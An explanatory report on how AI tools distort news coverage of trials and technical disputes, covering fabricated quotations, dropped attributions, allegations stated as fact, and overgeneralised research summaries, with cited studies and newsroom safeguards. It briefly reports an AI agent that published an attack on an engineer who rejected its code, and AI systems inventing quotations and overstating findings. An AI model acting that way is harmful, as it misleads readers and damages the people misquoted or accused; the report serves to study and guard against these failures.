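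Documented examples of AI tools making these mistakes in trial reports are hard to find. The mistakes may be uncommon, or people may rarely notice them because the number matches the record and the sentence sounds normal.

People make the same kind of mistake. Thorne's article on AI hallucinations, published in September 2024, states that Walters "successfully sued" OpenAI over the false summary. Walters had sued but had not won, and a Georgia court dismissed the case in May 2025. An AI search tool that retrieved the article would find the false claim in a respectable source.

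To check a figure, a reporter should find it in the source and note whether it is what prosecutors charged, the plaintiff requested, the jury awarded or the judge imposed. The reporter should take a damages award from the verdict or judgment, and a sentence from the judgment alone. Convictions should be checked count by count, because a guilty verdict on some counts doesn't establish the outcome of the others. Any maximum sentence in a script should be labeled as a maximum and attributed to whoever calculated it.

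### Quotations

On 14 April 2026 The New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, on politicians who had switched parties. According to the Times, he said in a March speech that "if these turncoats have any shred of integrity left," they should resign that night and run in by-elections.

The *New York Times* published a quotation that an AI tool had falsely attributed to Pierre Poilievre. A reporter had asked the tool for material, and it had presented its own summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article, by the paper's Canada bureau chief, also ran in print on page A7, and that the Times did not correct it until 1 May. In the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the Times faulted the reporter for not verifying the tool's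 output.

The corrected article quotes an April speech in which Poilievre said constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out". Tobitt prints both versions. In the real remark, Poilievre proposed a way for voters to remove a politician, whereas the false quotation had him demanding that politicians resign at once. He also did not use the word "turncoats" in the April speech.

Two months earlier the technology site Ars Technica had made a similar mistake while covering a dispute. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, had apparently published an attack on the software engineer Scott Shambaugh for rejecting its code. Ars Technica's story of 13 February attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog post about the attack, but he objected in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had never written the words. In one of the false quotations, he supposedly warned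 that inaccurate content "can become part of a persistent public record". TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that by 15 February the site had taken the story down and its editor had apologised.

Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had been unable to open his blog, which blocks AI tools from copying it, and had made up something plausible. The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave a different explanation, reported in Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards had tried a tool meant to extract passages word for word. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes. Tobitt adds that Edwards had pasted the blog post into ChatGPT and did not check his notes against the original before writing.

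Edwards's account is the better evidence because he was describing his own work, but it also makes him look less careless than Shambaugh's would. If Edwards is right, giving a model the correct text is not enough to prevent false quotations.

Models also invent quotations when they lack the text. A reporter at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise experts' quotations from an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and made up its results. The newspaper removed seven paragraphs in May 2026. Working from summaries is risky even when they are partly accurate. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and publishing executive, used AI summaries of reports to write his blog, and a journalist found unverifiable quotations in 15 of its 53 posts.

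A correct quotation can also become wrong during editing. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, describes how AI "fixed" some quotations while he was editing his book about AI and truth. After publication, 26 quotations failed scrutiny, although the book had been through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes.

Rosenbaum's editors caught the errors that "announced themselves", such as dead links, but missed some that read cleanly. A paraphrase in quotation marks usually reads cleanly because it tends to resemble something the person might say, so an editor who knows the subject finds it believable. It may also be better phrased than real speech. The quotation marks imply that somebody copied the words from a source, and a detail such as "in a speech in March" strengthens that impression.

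In a trial, the difference between what a witness assumed and what a witness knew can decide the case. Suppose an accountant at the pension-fund trial says of the treasurer, "I assumed he wanted the money moved." If a model shortens this to "He wanted the money moved" and keeps the quotation marks, it misquotes the accountant as stating as fact something the jury may have to decide.

Someone has to check each quotation in the final version, after any AI editing, against the recording, transcript or filing. If the words are not there, removing the quotation marks may not be enough, because the paraphrase may also be wrong.

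Ars Technica has since adopted a stricter rule that bars its staff from using AI to generate, extract or summarise material they attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. In trial coverage, that would rule out most uses of AI summaries of testimony. A newsroom that finds this too strict could let reporters use AI to find a passage, as long as they read it and copy the words from the original.

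### Whether newer models make fewer of these errors

The evidence on names and figures is encouraging but indirect. In Suzgun and colleagues' test on BBC stories, only 3 per cent of the chatbots' errors were misreadings of the correct source. Current models therefore seem fairly good at extracting details once they have the right article. However, the test did not include older models, and a short news story is much easier to read than a long court file.

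The evidence on quotations is weaker. The EBU and BBC study of AI assistants checked quotations in 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the check on the latest models. The incidents at Ars Technica, the Times and Berlingske show that reporters were still publishing false quotations from AI tools in 2026. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many accurate quotations reporters took from AI tools. The editors' note on Poilievre does not name the tool, so it may not have been a recent one. Having a new model is not yet a good reason for a newsroom to skip checking quotations.

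### What exact matching can catch

A simple program can do much of this checking without a language model. For each passage in quotation marks in the script, it searches the source for the same words in the same order. Before comparing, it converts both texts to the same style of capitals, spaces, dashes and quotation marks. If a quotation contains an ellipsis or square brackets, the program splits it there and looks for each piece separately. A person then checks anything the program cannot find, ideally with the closest passage in the source shown beside it.

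A program that checks quotations should allow for some editing of speech. Northeastern University's *Whose Quotes Get Cleaned Up?* (2026) points out that the Times' guidelines tell writers to omit "um" and let them delete false starts. The program can ignore a short list of sounds like "um", but it should not ignore short words in general, because "not" is one of them. A person should approve any deleted false start.

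The same program can list every name and number in the script that does not occur in the source, provided it treats "$2 million" and "$2,000,000" as equal. It would have flagged the false quotations attributed to Poilievre and Shambaugh if someone had given it the speech and the blog post. It should also have flagged Walters's name, since there was no reason for the complaint to include it.

A text search would miss most of the figure errors in the table above, because the numbers all appear in the sources. It might well have missed Hoodline's error too. If the account name ran into the post, the source text contained "San Mateo County District Attorney" followed by the accused man's name, just as Hoodline printed them. A text search also cannot check a photograph.

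A match shows only that the words occur somewhere in the source. If a prosecutor questioning the treasurer says "you took the money", the words will match the transcript even if the script attributes them to a witness. Someone still has to read the lines around each match to see who was speaking and whether it was a question. The program also has to search the original document, because Edwards's false quotations would have matched his own notes.

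## Lost attribution and allegations stated as fact

A text search can find words that a model has added to a draft, but not words it has left out. If a summary drops "prosecutors say", every remaining word may match the source, but the allegation now reads as fact.

A sentence can lose its attribution in stages. The invented example in the table, from the pension-fund trial, starts with a speaker, a reporting verb and a qualifier, and loses one of them at each step.

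| What goes | What is left | How the audience will take it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The fund's former auditor testified that the treasurer had probably approved the transfers." | One witness's sworn opinion, with some doubt |
| The qualifier | "The fund's former auditor testified that the treasurer had approved the transfers." | One witness's sworn account of a fact |
| The speaker | "The court heard that the treasurer had approved the transfers." | Something that somebody said in court |
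| The reporting verb | "The treasurer approved the transfers." | An established fact |

The first cut removes "probably", so the sentence still attributes the claim to the auditor but misstates the testimony. The defence may have spent an hour of cross-examination on that word. The second cut introduces "the court heard", a common phrase in British court reports that applies to anything a person says aloud in the courtroom, including a prosecutor's opening statement. The third cut removes the attribution, so the outlet states as fact a claim that the jury has not yet considered.

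If the speaker and the reporting verb are cut first, the original becomes "The treasurer probably approved the transfers", which sounds like the outlet's own assessment of the evidence.

One tool may drop "probably" from the summary, another may drop the reference to the auditor from the script, and a third may drop the verb from the video title. An editor who compares each version only with the previous one sees a small change each time.

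### Other ways an allegation becomes a fact

The word "alleged" is even easier to drop than the name of the person making a claim, because it is a single adjective. If a treasurer accused of theft says the board authorised the transfers as loans, changing "the alleged theft" to "the theft" asserts that a crime took place when that is in dispute. Saying "alleged" once at the start of a podcast doesn't make it clear that statements over the next ten minutes are still allegations, especially to a listener who joins late.

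A script can also adopt one side's filing as its own narration. A prosecution brief usually tells a complete story, with a motive, an opportunity and an act, while the defence may only point to gaps. A model that has to explain what happened will find one ready-made answer in the file. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) examines a related problem in models that predict verdicts. The descriptions of facts in such tests tend to follow the prosecution's version. On 3,412 real South Korean cases that ended in acquittal, a leading system built for the task predicted "guilty" 83 per cent of the time. The systems ran on small models from 2024 and predicted verdicts rather than reporting on trials, so the figure doesn't measure how often news scripts go wrong. It does show how strongly a one-sided account can influence a model that has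 no other account to compare it with.

Leaving out a denial does similar damage, even if every accusation is attributed. Often the denial is missing because it is in a separate document that the defence filed weeks later, so a summary of the complaint alone cannot include it. The reporter has to look for it and, if there is none yet, should say in the script that the treasurer has not responded.

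AI-assisted coverage can also mistake allegations for findings when it reports procedural rulings. In a US federal civil case, a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a valid legal claim. The written decision may therefore contain the sentence "The treasurer moved $2 million to a private account", with a single note pages earlier that the facts come from the complaint. A model that retrieves only the later page can produce "The judge wrote that the treasurer moved $2 million to a private account". The judge did write that, but has not found that it happened. The same mistake can favour the defendant. If the judge dismisses the case because the plaintiff sued too late, the headline "Judge clears treasurer" is wrong, since nobody has decided what the treasurer did.

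Passive phrases such as "is seen as", "is believed to" and "is considered" look like attribution but name nobody. "The treasurer is seen as responsible for the losses" could rest on a court filing, a board member's remark or nothing. An editor can ask "By whom?" and cut the sentence if there is no source in the file.

Some AI rewrites keep the word "alleged" but no longer say who is accused. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026) gives an example from an AI retelling of an Italian crime report. The original article said that a man had persuaded his former partner to come to his home and had then allegedly raped her. In the retelling, the two talked and the conversation "escalated into an alleged sexual assault". This wording still marks the assault as alleged, but because the conversation is the grammatical subject, it no longer reports that anyone accuses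 the man of committing it.

### The TikTok litigation study

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested three AI tools on the kind of file a reporter might build while covering a legal dispute. The file contained 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Their five queries ranged in scope from the dominant arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers.

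Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, Google's tool for questioning a set of documents, each answered the five queries with 10, 100 and 300 documents, giving 15 answers each. ChatGPT, running GPT-5, accepted only 100 documents per project, so it gave 10 answers, for a total of 40. Gemini took in all the documents at once, about 923,000 tokens in the largest condition, while ChatGPT and NotebookLM retrieved passages. NotebookLM also attaches citations to its answers.

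One of the researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence and found at least one hallucination in 12 of the 40 (30 per cent). The rate was 40 per cent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 per cent for NotebookLM. Faulty answers contained an average of four errors each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and one and a half for ChatGPT. Half of the errors were moderate and 14 per cent were "alarming". In one of the alarming errors, ChatGPT described the ban as US lawmakers' response to Chinese policy, a claim that was not in the source it cited.

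The kinds of error matter more here than the rate. Several answers contained fabricated quotations, but most errors did not involve invented people or numbers. In some, the tool confidently described a document with no basis in the text, for example saying that an article was "written for a general audience". In others, it dropped the attribution. It stated a senator's opinion at a hearing about TikTok's dangers as fact, and it presented worries that a news article had quoted from a source as its own assertions. It also used the phrase "is seen as" without saying who held that view. NotebookLM made these mistakes too, but less often.

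A newsroom that checked only names, figures and quotations would have passed many of these answers. Hagar and colleagues suggest also checking who made each claim, and whether the document makes the argument or only mentions it.

The study is small, and the paper presents its results as pointing to types of error, not as exact rates. It covered one topic, with one annotator and tools from July and August 2025. NotebookLM's 13 per cent is two faulty answers out of 15, and two more would have doubled it, so the lead of the tool with citations may be partly luck. The 30 per cent figure is not a rate of attribution loss, because nearly all the errors fell into a "miscellaneous" category and the paper does not count how many involved a missing speaker.

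The paper also appears to swap two counts of faulty answers. It gives "4 of 10 for Gemini; 6 of 15 for ChatGPT", but ChatGPT was the tool with 10 answers. If the counts are exchanged and multiplied by each tool's average number of hallucinations per faulty answer, the total is 36 hallucinations. The five alarming ones are 14 per cent of that total, which matches the figure the paper reports. The printed counts would give 31 hallucinations and 16 per cent. The swap doesn't change the share of faulty answers, which is 40 per cent for both tools.

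### Whether newer models keep the attribution

The larger experiment by Park and colleagues used models from 2025 and 2026, though small and cheap ones: GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models rewrote 2,000 English-language news articles, both as summaries of roughly half the original length and as stories of about 200 words from the viewpoint of an assigned narrator, such as a witness, a victim or a journalist. Models from the other two families then compared each rewrite with its source article.

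The judges looked for several kinds of distortion, including "claim laundering", in which a rewrite drops an attribution such as "police said" and states the claim as fact. On average they flagged it in 45 per cent of summaries and 34 per cent of stories. Some judges were much stricter than others (the standard deviation for summaries was 24.5 percentage points), so the true rate for summaries could be much lower or higher. Even the low end of that range would be a serious problem in a daily trial podcast.

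The lower figure for stories doesn't mean they are safer, because the AI judges excused some changes as natural for the narrator but made no such allowance for summaries. Counting phrases from a list, without an AI judge, gave 0.65 attributions per 100 words in summaries and 0.28 in stories. At average lengths, that is about two attributions per summary and one for every two stories.

Stories also obscured who had done what to whom, or what had caused what, more often than summaries did. Two judges agreed that there was an unjustified distortion of this kind in 6.4 per cent of stories and 0.4 per cent of summaries. About two-thirds of the errors that concerned the perpetrator and had a clear direction reduced that person's responsibility. A dramatised script can therefore present the prosecution's claims as fact and also obscure what the defendant did.

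An ordinary fact-check would miss much of this. Of 1,445 stories that were not about neutral events such as trade or sport, 562 contained nothing that contradicted the source article. At least one AI judge still found a distortion of responsibility in about a third of those 562, although two judges agreed in only 27. People also have trouble deciding what counts as a distortion. When three of the researchers relabelled 50 cases on which the AI judges had split, all three agreed on only 15.

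Larger models have a related weakness. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the conclusions of research reports written by seven AI systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with the documents the reports cited. On every set of questions, at least 22 per cent of each system's conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence, and for Gemini Deep Research the share was 85 to 93 per cent. Overstating a conclusion in a research report is a different error from leaving out who made a claim in a news story, but a system that turns mixed studies into a firm conclusion might well do the same with mixed testimony.

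A new model can also err by being too cautious. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) tracked individual claims as models rewrote paragraphs, and reports that GPT-6 Astra softened and retracted more claims than the other models compared. The result held whichever of three AI systems did the tracking. In trial coverage, it is an error to change "the jury found the treasurer guilty" to "the treasurer allegedly stole the money" after a conviction. A newsroom that changes models may therefore need to watch for a different mistake.

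### Why models drop attribution

Compression is the most obvious cause. A summary has to leave something out, and a system whose task is to preserve the facts can treat "the auditor testified that" as expendable. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), which studies AI assistants that save short notes from conversations for later use, found that models meant to catch this problem also put facts ahead of attribution. In one test, an assistant was told "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg" and saved a note that Alice had been promoted to admin, with an approximate date that nobody had mentioned.

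Kwon asked two models whether notes like this would mislead a later reader. Of 20 notes that Kwon had labelled misleading, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 14 and Claude Sonnet 5 missed 10. The models' stated reason was that the note captured the "core fact", so they had checked whether it kept the claim but not whether it kept the source. The sample is small and one person labelled it, but a reporter who uses an assistant with a memory through a six-week trial runs the same risk. A rumour heard in the corridor in week one could lose its source and be treated as background fact by week three.

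Compression cannot be the whole explanation, because the tools in the TikTok study had room to spare and used some of it for commentary that the documents did not support. Training probably contributes, because people and automated graders score a model's answers, and a direct answer can look more helpful than one full of "according to". *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that models tend to favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty. That finding is consistent with lost attribution, but it concerns a model's doubts about its own answers, not its handling of other people's claims. GPT-6 Astra's caution also suggests that training does not affect every model the same way.

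A third proposal is that models separate belief from fact poorly. The main evidence comes from KaBLE, a benchmark of 13,000 questions across 13 tasks, introduced in *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024). It pairs true and false statements with different ways of expressing them. Some questions ask whether a statement is true. Others give a belief, such as "I believe that X", and ask whether the speaker believes X. The right answer to these belief questions is yes, even if X is false.

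The published version tested 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the journal article, the results were:

| Task | Models from before GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying true statements | 84.8% correct | 91.1% correct |
| Verifying false statements | 71.5% correct | 91.5% correct |
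| "I believe that…": drop when the belief is false | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| "Mary believes that…": drop when the belief is false | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The large first-person drop, which attracted attention, is weak evidence about court reporting. A sentence such as "the auditor testified that" resembles Mary's belief much more than the user's own, and the newer models' accuracy hardly dropped on beliefs like Mary's. The first-person error also differs from stating an allegation as fact, because the models corrected the user's false belief when they should have acknowledged what the user had said.

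Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, traced that failure to models misunderstanding the task. They gave KaBLE's first-person questions to 10 models with publicly available weights, in 18 phrasings. The accuracy gap between true and false beliefs ranged from 50 percentage points for "I vaguely remember" to minus 14 for "I seriously doubt". Models answered correctly on 25 per cent of false claims when their written reasoning checked whether the claim was true, and on 76 per cent when it did not. For phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think", telling the models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 48 to 81 per cent, while telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37 per cent.

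So the models could distinguish what someone believes from whether it is true once the instructions made clear that this was the task. Compression and a tendency to write confidently therefore seem to explain lost attribution better than an inability to tell belief from fact, though no experiment has separated these causes in news writing. The result also suggests trying an instruction that tells the model to report who said what without judging whether it is true.

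### Human reporters drop attribution too

Human journalists also lose attribution. 404 Media's headline about the Indiana court transcript kept "Judge Says" but left out the judge's uncertainty, the first cut in the table above. Headline writers have always had to fit accusations into a few words, and a reporter on deadline can slip from writing "prosecutors say" to stating the allegation as fact.

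Human-written crime stories can affect how guilty a suspect seems. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) collected ratings from people who read stories from US newspapers and judged both how likely the suspect was to be guilty and how much the author seemed to believe the suspect was guilty. It then built models to predict such ratings from the wording. The study was not designed to count missing attributions, so it gives no human rate to compare with the AI figures.

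People do worse than AI on one narrow measure, the share of verbs that are passives with no agent, such as "the village was burned". The share was 11.6 per cent in the original articles that Park and colleagues collected, 9.6 per cent in the AI summaries and 5.9 per cent in the stories. However, many such passives are harmless ("the man was arrested"), and active sentences can also hide who acted, as one did with the accused man in the retelling of the Italian case.

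A fair comparison would give reporters and models the same court documents, word limit and deadline, then count the unattributed allegations in each version. None of these studies did that, so they cannot show that AI drops attribution more often than people do.

Even if AI systems and journalists dropped attribution equally often, the consequences would differ. A careless headline usually sits above an article that names the accuser, whereas an AI answer may be all that a person reads, since few users of news chatbots regularly click through to the sources. A reporter who was in the courtroom can also tell an editor who said something, while a model's summary may not include that information. An outlet that publishes an allegation as fact can face a defamation claim whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence.

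Some attributions should be cut. Kwon points out that omitting "according to the AP" from a news summary is often appropriate, and that a script that attributed the date of every hearing would be unbearable. The need for attribution depends on whether anyone disputes the claim and whether a court has settled it. A script can say "The trial opened on Monday" without attribution, but it should say who alleges that the treasurer approved the transfers until the treasurer admits it or a jury finds it. After that, the script should cite the admission or the verdict.

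### Drafting so that attribution survives

The surest remedy is to record the speaker before any prose exists. In place of a request to summarise a hearing, a reporter can ask the model for a list of claims, and have it write the script only from that list. For the auditor's evidence, an entry might read:

- **Speaker:** the fund's former auditor, a prosecution witness
- **Occasion:** testimony, Tuesday, under cross-examination
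- **Exact words:** "He probably approved them."
- **Source:** court recording, with the time of the answer
- **Other side:** the treasurer denies approving the transfers

An entry goes into the script only if it names the speaker and gives the exact words. The model is then less likely to drop the auditor's name, because the name is part of the material rather than an introductory phrase it can trim. If the "other side" line is blank, the reporter can see that a denial may be missing.

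Good evidence supports part of this method. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, built a system that summarises several documents at once. It splits each document into separate claims and, for each claim, copies a passage word for word from the source. An ordinary program then searches the document for that passage and drops the claim if it cannot find it. The system groups claims that say the same thing, flags those that conflict, and writes a summary in which every sentence ends with a code leading back to the passages. People needed less than a third of the usual time to check each claim. The system also found 64 per cent of the supporting evidence for claims that drew on several documents, up from 38 per cent.

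*Where did you get that?* (B, Conroy and colleagues, 2025) reports an older experiment, from 2023, that supports the same conclusion. A program picked out a document's most important sentences, and GPT-3.5 paraphrased them. A second program then picked the source sentences that best matched each line of the summary. Analysts judged that these sentences fully supported the line more often than when GPT-3.5 wrote the summary from the whole document.

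Both methods keep track of the passage but not the speaker. A link to a passage from a complaint can be correct even if the passage never mentions that the plaintiff is speaking, so the entry needs a separate line for the speaker, which a person should fill in or confirm. Guan is also clear that a link guarantees only that the passage exists, not that it supports the sentence.

Instructions to the model also help if they are specific. A reasonable instruction for a trial script would tell the model to name the speaker in every sentence that reports a disputed claim, keep the speaker's own qualifier, say whether the words come from a filing, testimony or a ruling, and not judge whether the claim is true. The last part draws on Nguyen and Salim's result, but they tested short statements, not court reports. Before relying on the wording, a newsroom should try it on a few old cases whose records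 it knows well.

A second model acting as defence lawyer can look for what the draft has left out. Jeong and Lee had a model argue for the accused at each stage of the reasoning. On the real acquittals, one version of their system wrongly predicted "guilty" in 17 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for the earlier system. But in another of their tests, adding the lawyer cut wrongful guilty predictions from 53 to 11 per cent and raised the share of guilty defendants it wrongly cleared from 4 to 34 per cent. In a newsroom, the second model should therefore only list omissions, such as an unreported denial, for the reporter to look up, and should not rewrite the script.

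Software can also compare a draft with its source and warn when an attribution has disappeared. Kwon's tool does this with a list of phrases such as "sources say". In political news, 91 per cent of the passages the list flagged were attributions, but it found only about half of those present because attributions can be worded in many other ways. On a sample of 200 sentences, asking a small model whether each one attributed a claim raised the share found from 45 to 60 per cent. A warning is therefore worth following up, but a draft that triggers none may still have lost attributions.

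When space is short, cuts should spare the attribution and qualifiers such as "probably". A script can lose "the fund's former", the day of the hearing and "that" without changing what anyone claimed. The headline "Auditor: Treasurer probably approved transfers" keeps both the attribution and the qualifier in five words, the same length as "The treasurer approved the transfers."

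## Technical disputes and overstated findings

In a technical dispute, a reporter also has to preserve a claim's scope, meaning the cases it applies to. A sentence that names the speaker and keeps the reporting verb can still mislead if it leaves out the scope.

### How a technical dispute differs from a trial

A technical dispute, unlike a trial, may have no date for a decision. In August 2026 Daniel R. Simon, a researcher at Amazon Web Services, posted a draft claiming a fast quantum algorithm for a mathematical problem relevant to the security of some encryption. Three other researchers, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry, published a theorem against the approach and said they knew of no real way around it. Simon posted a revised version in October, and the other three did not withdraw their theorem. A script should therefore describe the dispute as it stood on the day of recording.

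A journal can also retract a paper years after publishing it. Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini 30 times to judge the quality of each of 217 studies that had been retracted or had other serious problems. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned the retraction or error, according to the University of Sheffield's *New research suggests ChatGPT ignores article retractions and errors*. The model is small and old, but the safeguard for any model is to look up the paper on the journal's own site.

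In a technical dispute, the people who found a result, the specialists who can test it and the agency that sets the standards each know part of the answer, as one recent case shows.

### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published papers on lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the point closest to a given position, are so hard that cryptographers base encryption on them and expect it to withstand quantum computers. Many systems use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the systems more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit. Two US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use lattices with this extra structure.

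The main result, which has a machine-checked proof, is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, gives the running time as n^O(log n), where n is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed.

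That formula alone doesn't show how many steps an attack would take, because the "O" hides a number that multiplies the exponent. Both standards use n = 256. Without the "O", and with logarithms to base 2, the formula gives 256^8, or 2^64 steps, which a large computing effort could reach. But CIRG estimates that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far fewer than an attack on the smallest versions of the standards would need, so the hidden multiplier must be well over 15.

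The attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. The discovery is that security would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if designers increased n. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding components instead of increasing n. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and says a key question is whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

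The papers also contained good news that a short summary could easily omit. Anthropic found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for systems built on unstructured lattices.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). NIST was judging its own work, but the cryptographers had reached a compatible view three days earlier. Anthropic itself said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems.

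A second story broke in the same week, on 2 December, when three US government bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency says these discoveries are separate from the lattice work. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the US government will not say which systems are affected and that the experts who could explain are staying quiet.

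A model summarising the week's news could easily merge the two stories into "US agencies issue warning after AI breaks post-quantum encryption". That would reverse the official advice, since both the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption faster. NIST's statement makes the mistake more likely because it mentions Anthropic and the NSA in one sentence. It also refers to advances in "SI", short for "super intelligence", which is the US administration's term for AI in general, so a script should not report that NIST has warned about superintelligent machines.

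On 5 December 2026, the claims stood as follows:

| Claim | Scope | Who says so | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantum algorithm solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time | Some module lattices, as n grows | Anthropic | Proved |
| The algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA | The attack in its present form | CIRG; NIST "remains confident" in its standards | Expert assessment, which a better attack could change |
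| Improved attacks will threaten those standards | Future versions of the attack | Nobody has shown this; CIRG expects improvements of some kind | Open |
| AI companies have found weaknesses in other cryptography now in use | Systems that the agencies have not named | Three US government bodies, after the companies' disclosures | Announced, without details that outsiders could check |

### Four ways to overstate or understate a result

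The first common error is presenting a special case as general. The 2026 ABC News headline "Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption that protects the internet" attributes the claim to Anthropic and keeps the word "theoretical", but "that protects the internet" is too broad. Some web traffic relies on ML-KEM, but the algorithm Anthropic found poses no practical threat to it, and much of the internet's encryption does not use lattices.

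The same thing happened in July 2026, when Anthropic published two earlier attacks. The Hacker News (2026) ran a report whose web address contains the words "claude ai just cracked post quantum". The text of the report describes far narrower results, neither of which required changes to production software. One attack was on HAWK, a signature scheme that was one of nine candidates in a NIST selection process and not yet a standard. The other worked on a seven-round version of AES-128, a widely used cipher that scrambles data in ten rounds, and still needed an impractical amount of data.

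The second error is overstating the certainty of a finding. For example, a story might present a possible improvement to the lattice attack as an expected break, or a correlation as proof of causation.

In the third, coverage presents a company's announcement as a consensus. Deccan Chronicle's headline, *Anthropic AI Discovers New Theoretical Method to Break Encryption* (2026), doesn't attribute the claim to Anthropic. Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026) does, but the page's title tag, which browsers and search engines often display, reads "Claude AI finds theoretical attack on ML-KEM, ML-DSA". A search tool that took only the title would miss the subheading, where an MIT cryptographer says the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

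A phrase such as "experts confirmed" needs care. Anthropic wrote that it had consulted academics to check its July findings and had shown the HAWK attack to the scheme's designers before publication. Those are good practices, but until the academics comment publicly, Anthropic is the only source for any confirmation.

The last error is the opposite, presenting a settled point as open for the sake of balance. A podcast could invite one guest to argue that the lattice attack breaks ML-KEM and another to argue that it doesn't, although Anthropic and the reviewing cryptographers agree that it doesn't in its present form. Question headlines such as Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) have a similar effect on people who read no further. A programme that wants two sides could instead ask how soon someone might improve the attack, which specialists don't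 know.

### How often AI summaries broaden research findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the best-known measurement. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from 10 models and looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader: dropping the limits on who or what the researchers studied, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

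In one example, the original paper reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them and left out the weekly doses, the 26-week period and the placebo comparison.

The human comparison used 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The odds of a broadened conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Journalists or university press officers might have done worse than these specialists.

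Instructing the models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them more likely to produce a generalised conclusion, and raised the odds overall by a factor of 1.9. The table gives the share of summaries with such a conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20 per cent of which themselves contained one.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
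| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The three Claude models were the exception, as none differed significantly from the original abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies might cause them, much as telling people not to think of something makes them think of it.

The study itself shows how people can overstate a finding when they retell it. Its abstract says AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations, but the figure of 4.85 is a ratio of odds, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. In the table, ChatGPT-4o's 65 per cent is just over three times the original 20 per cent, but the odds are more than seven times as high. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* then reported "inaccurate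 conclusions" in up to 73 per cent of cases. That figure comes from one model under one prompt, and the researchers measured whether the wording was broader than the source, not whether it was false, so some of the broader statements may well be true.

### The Science press team's test

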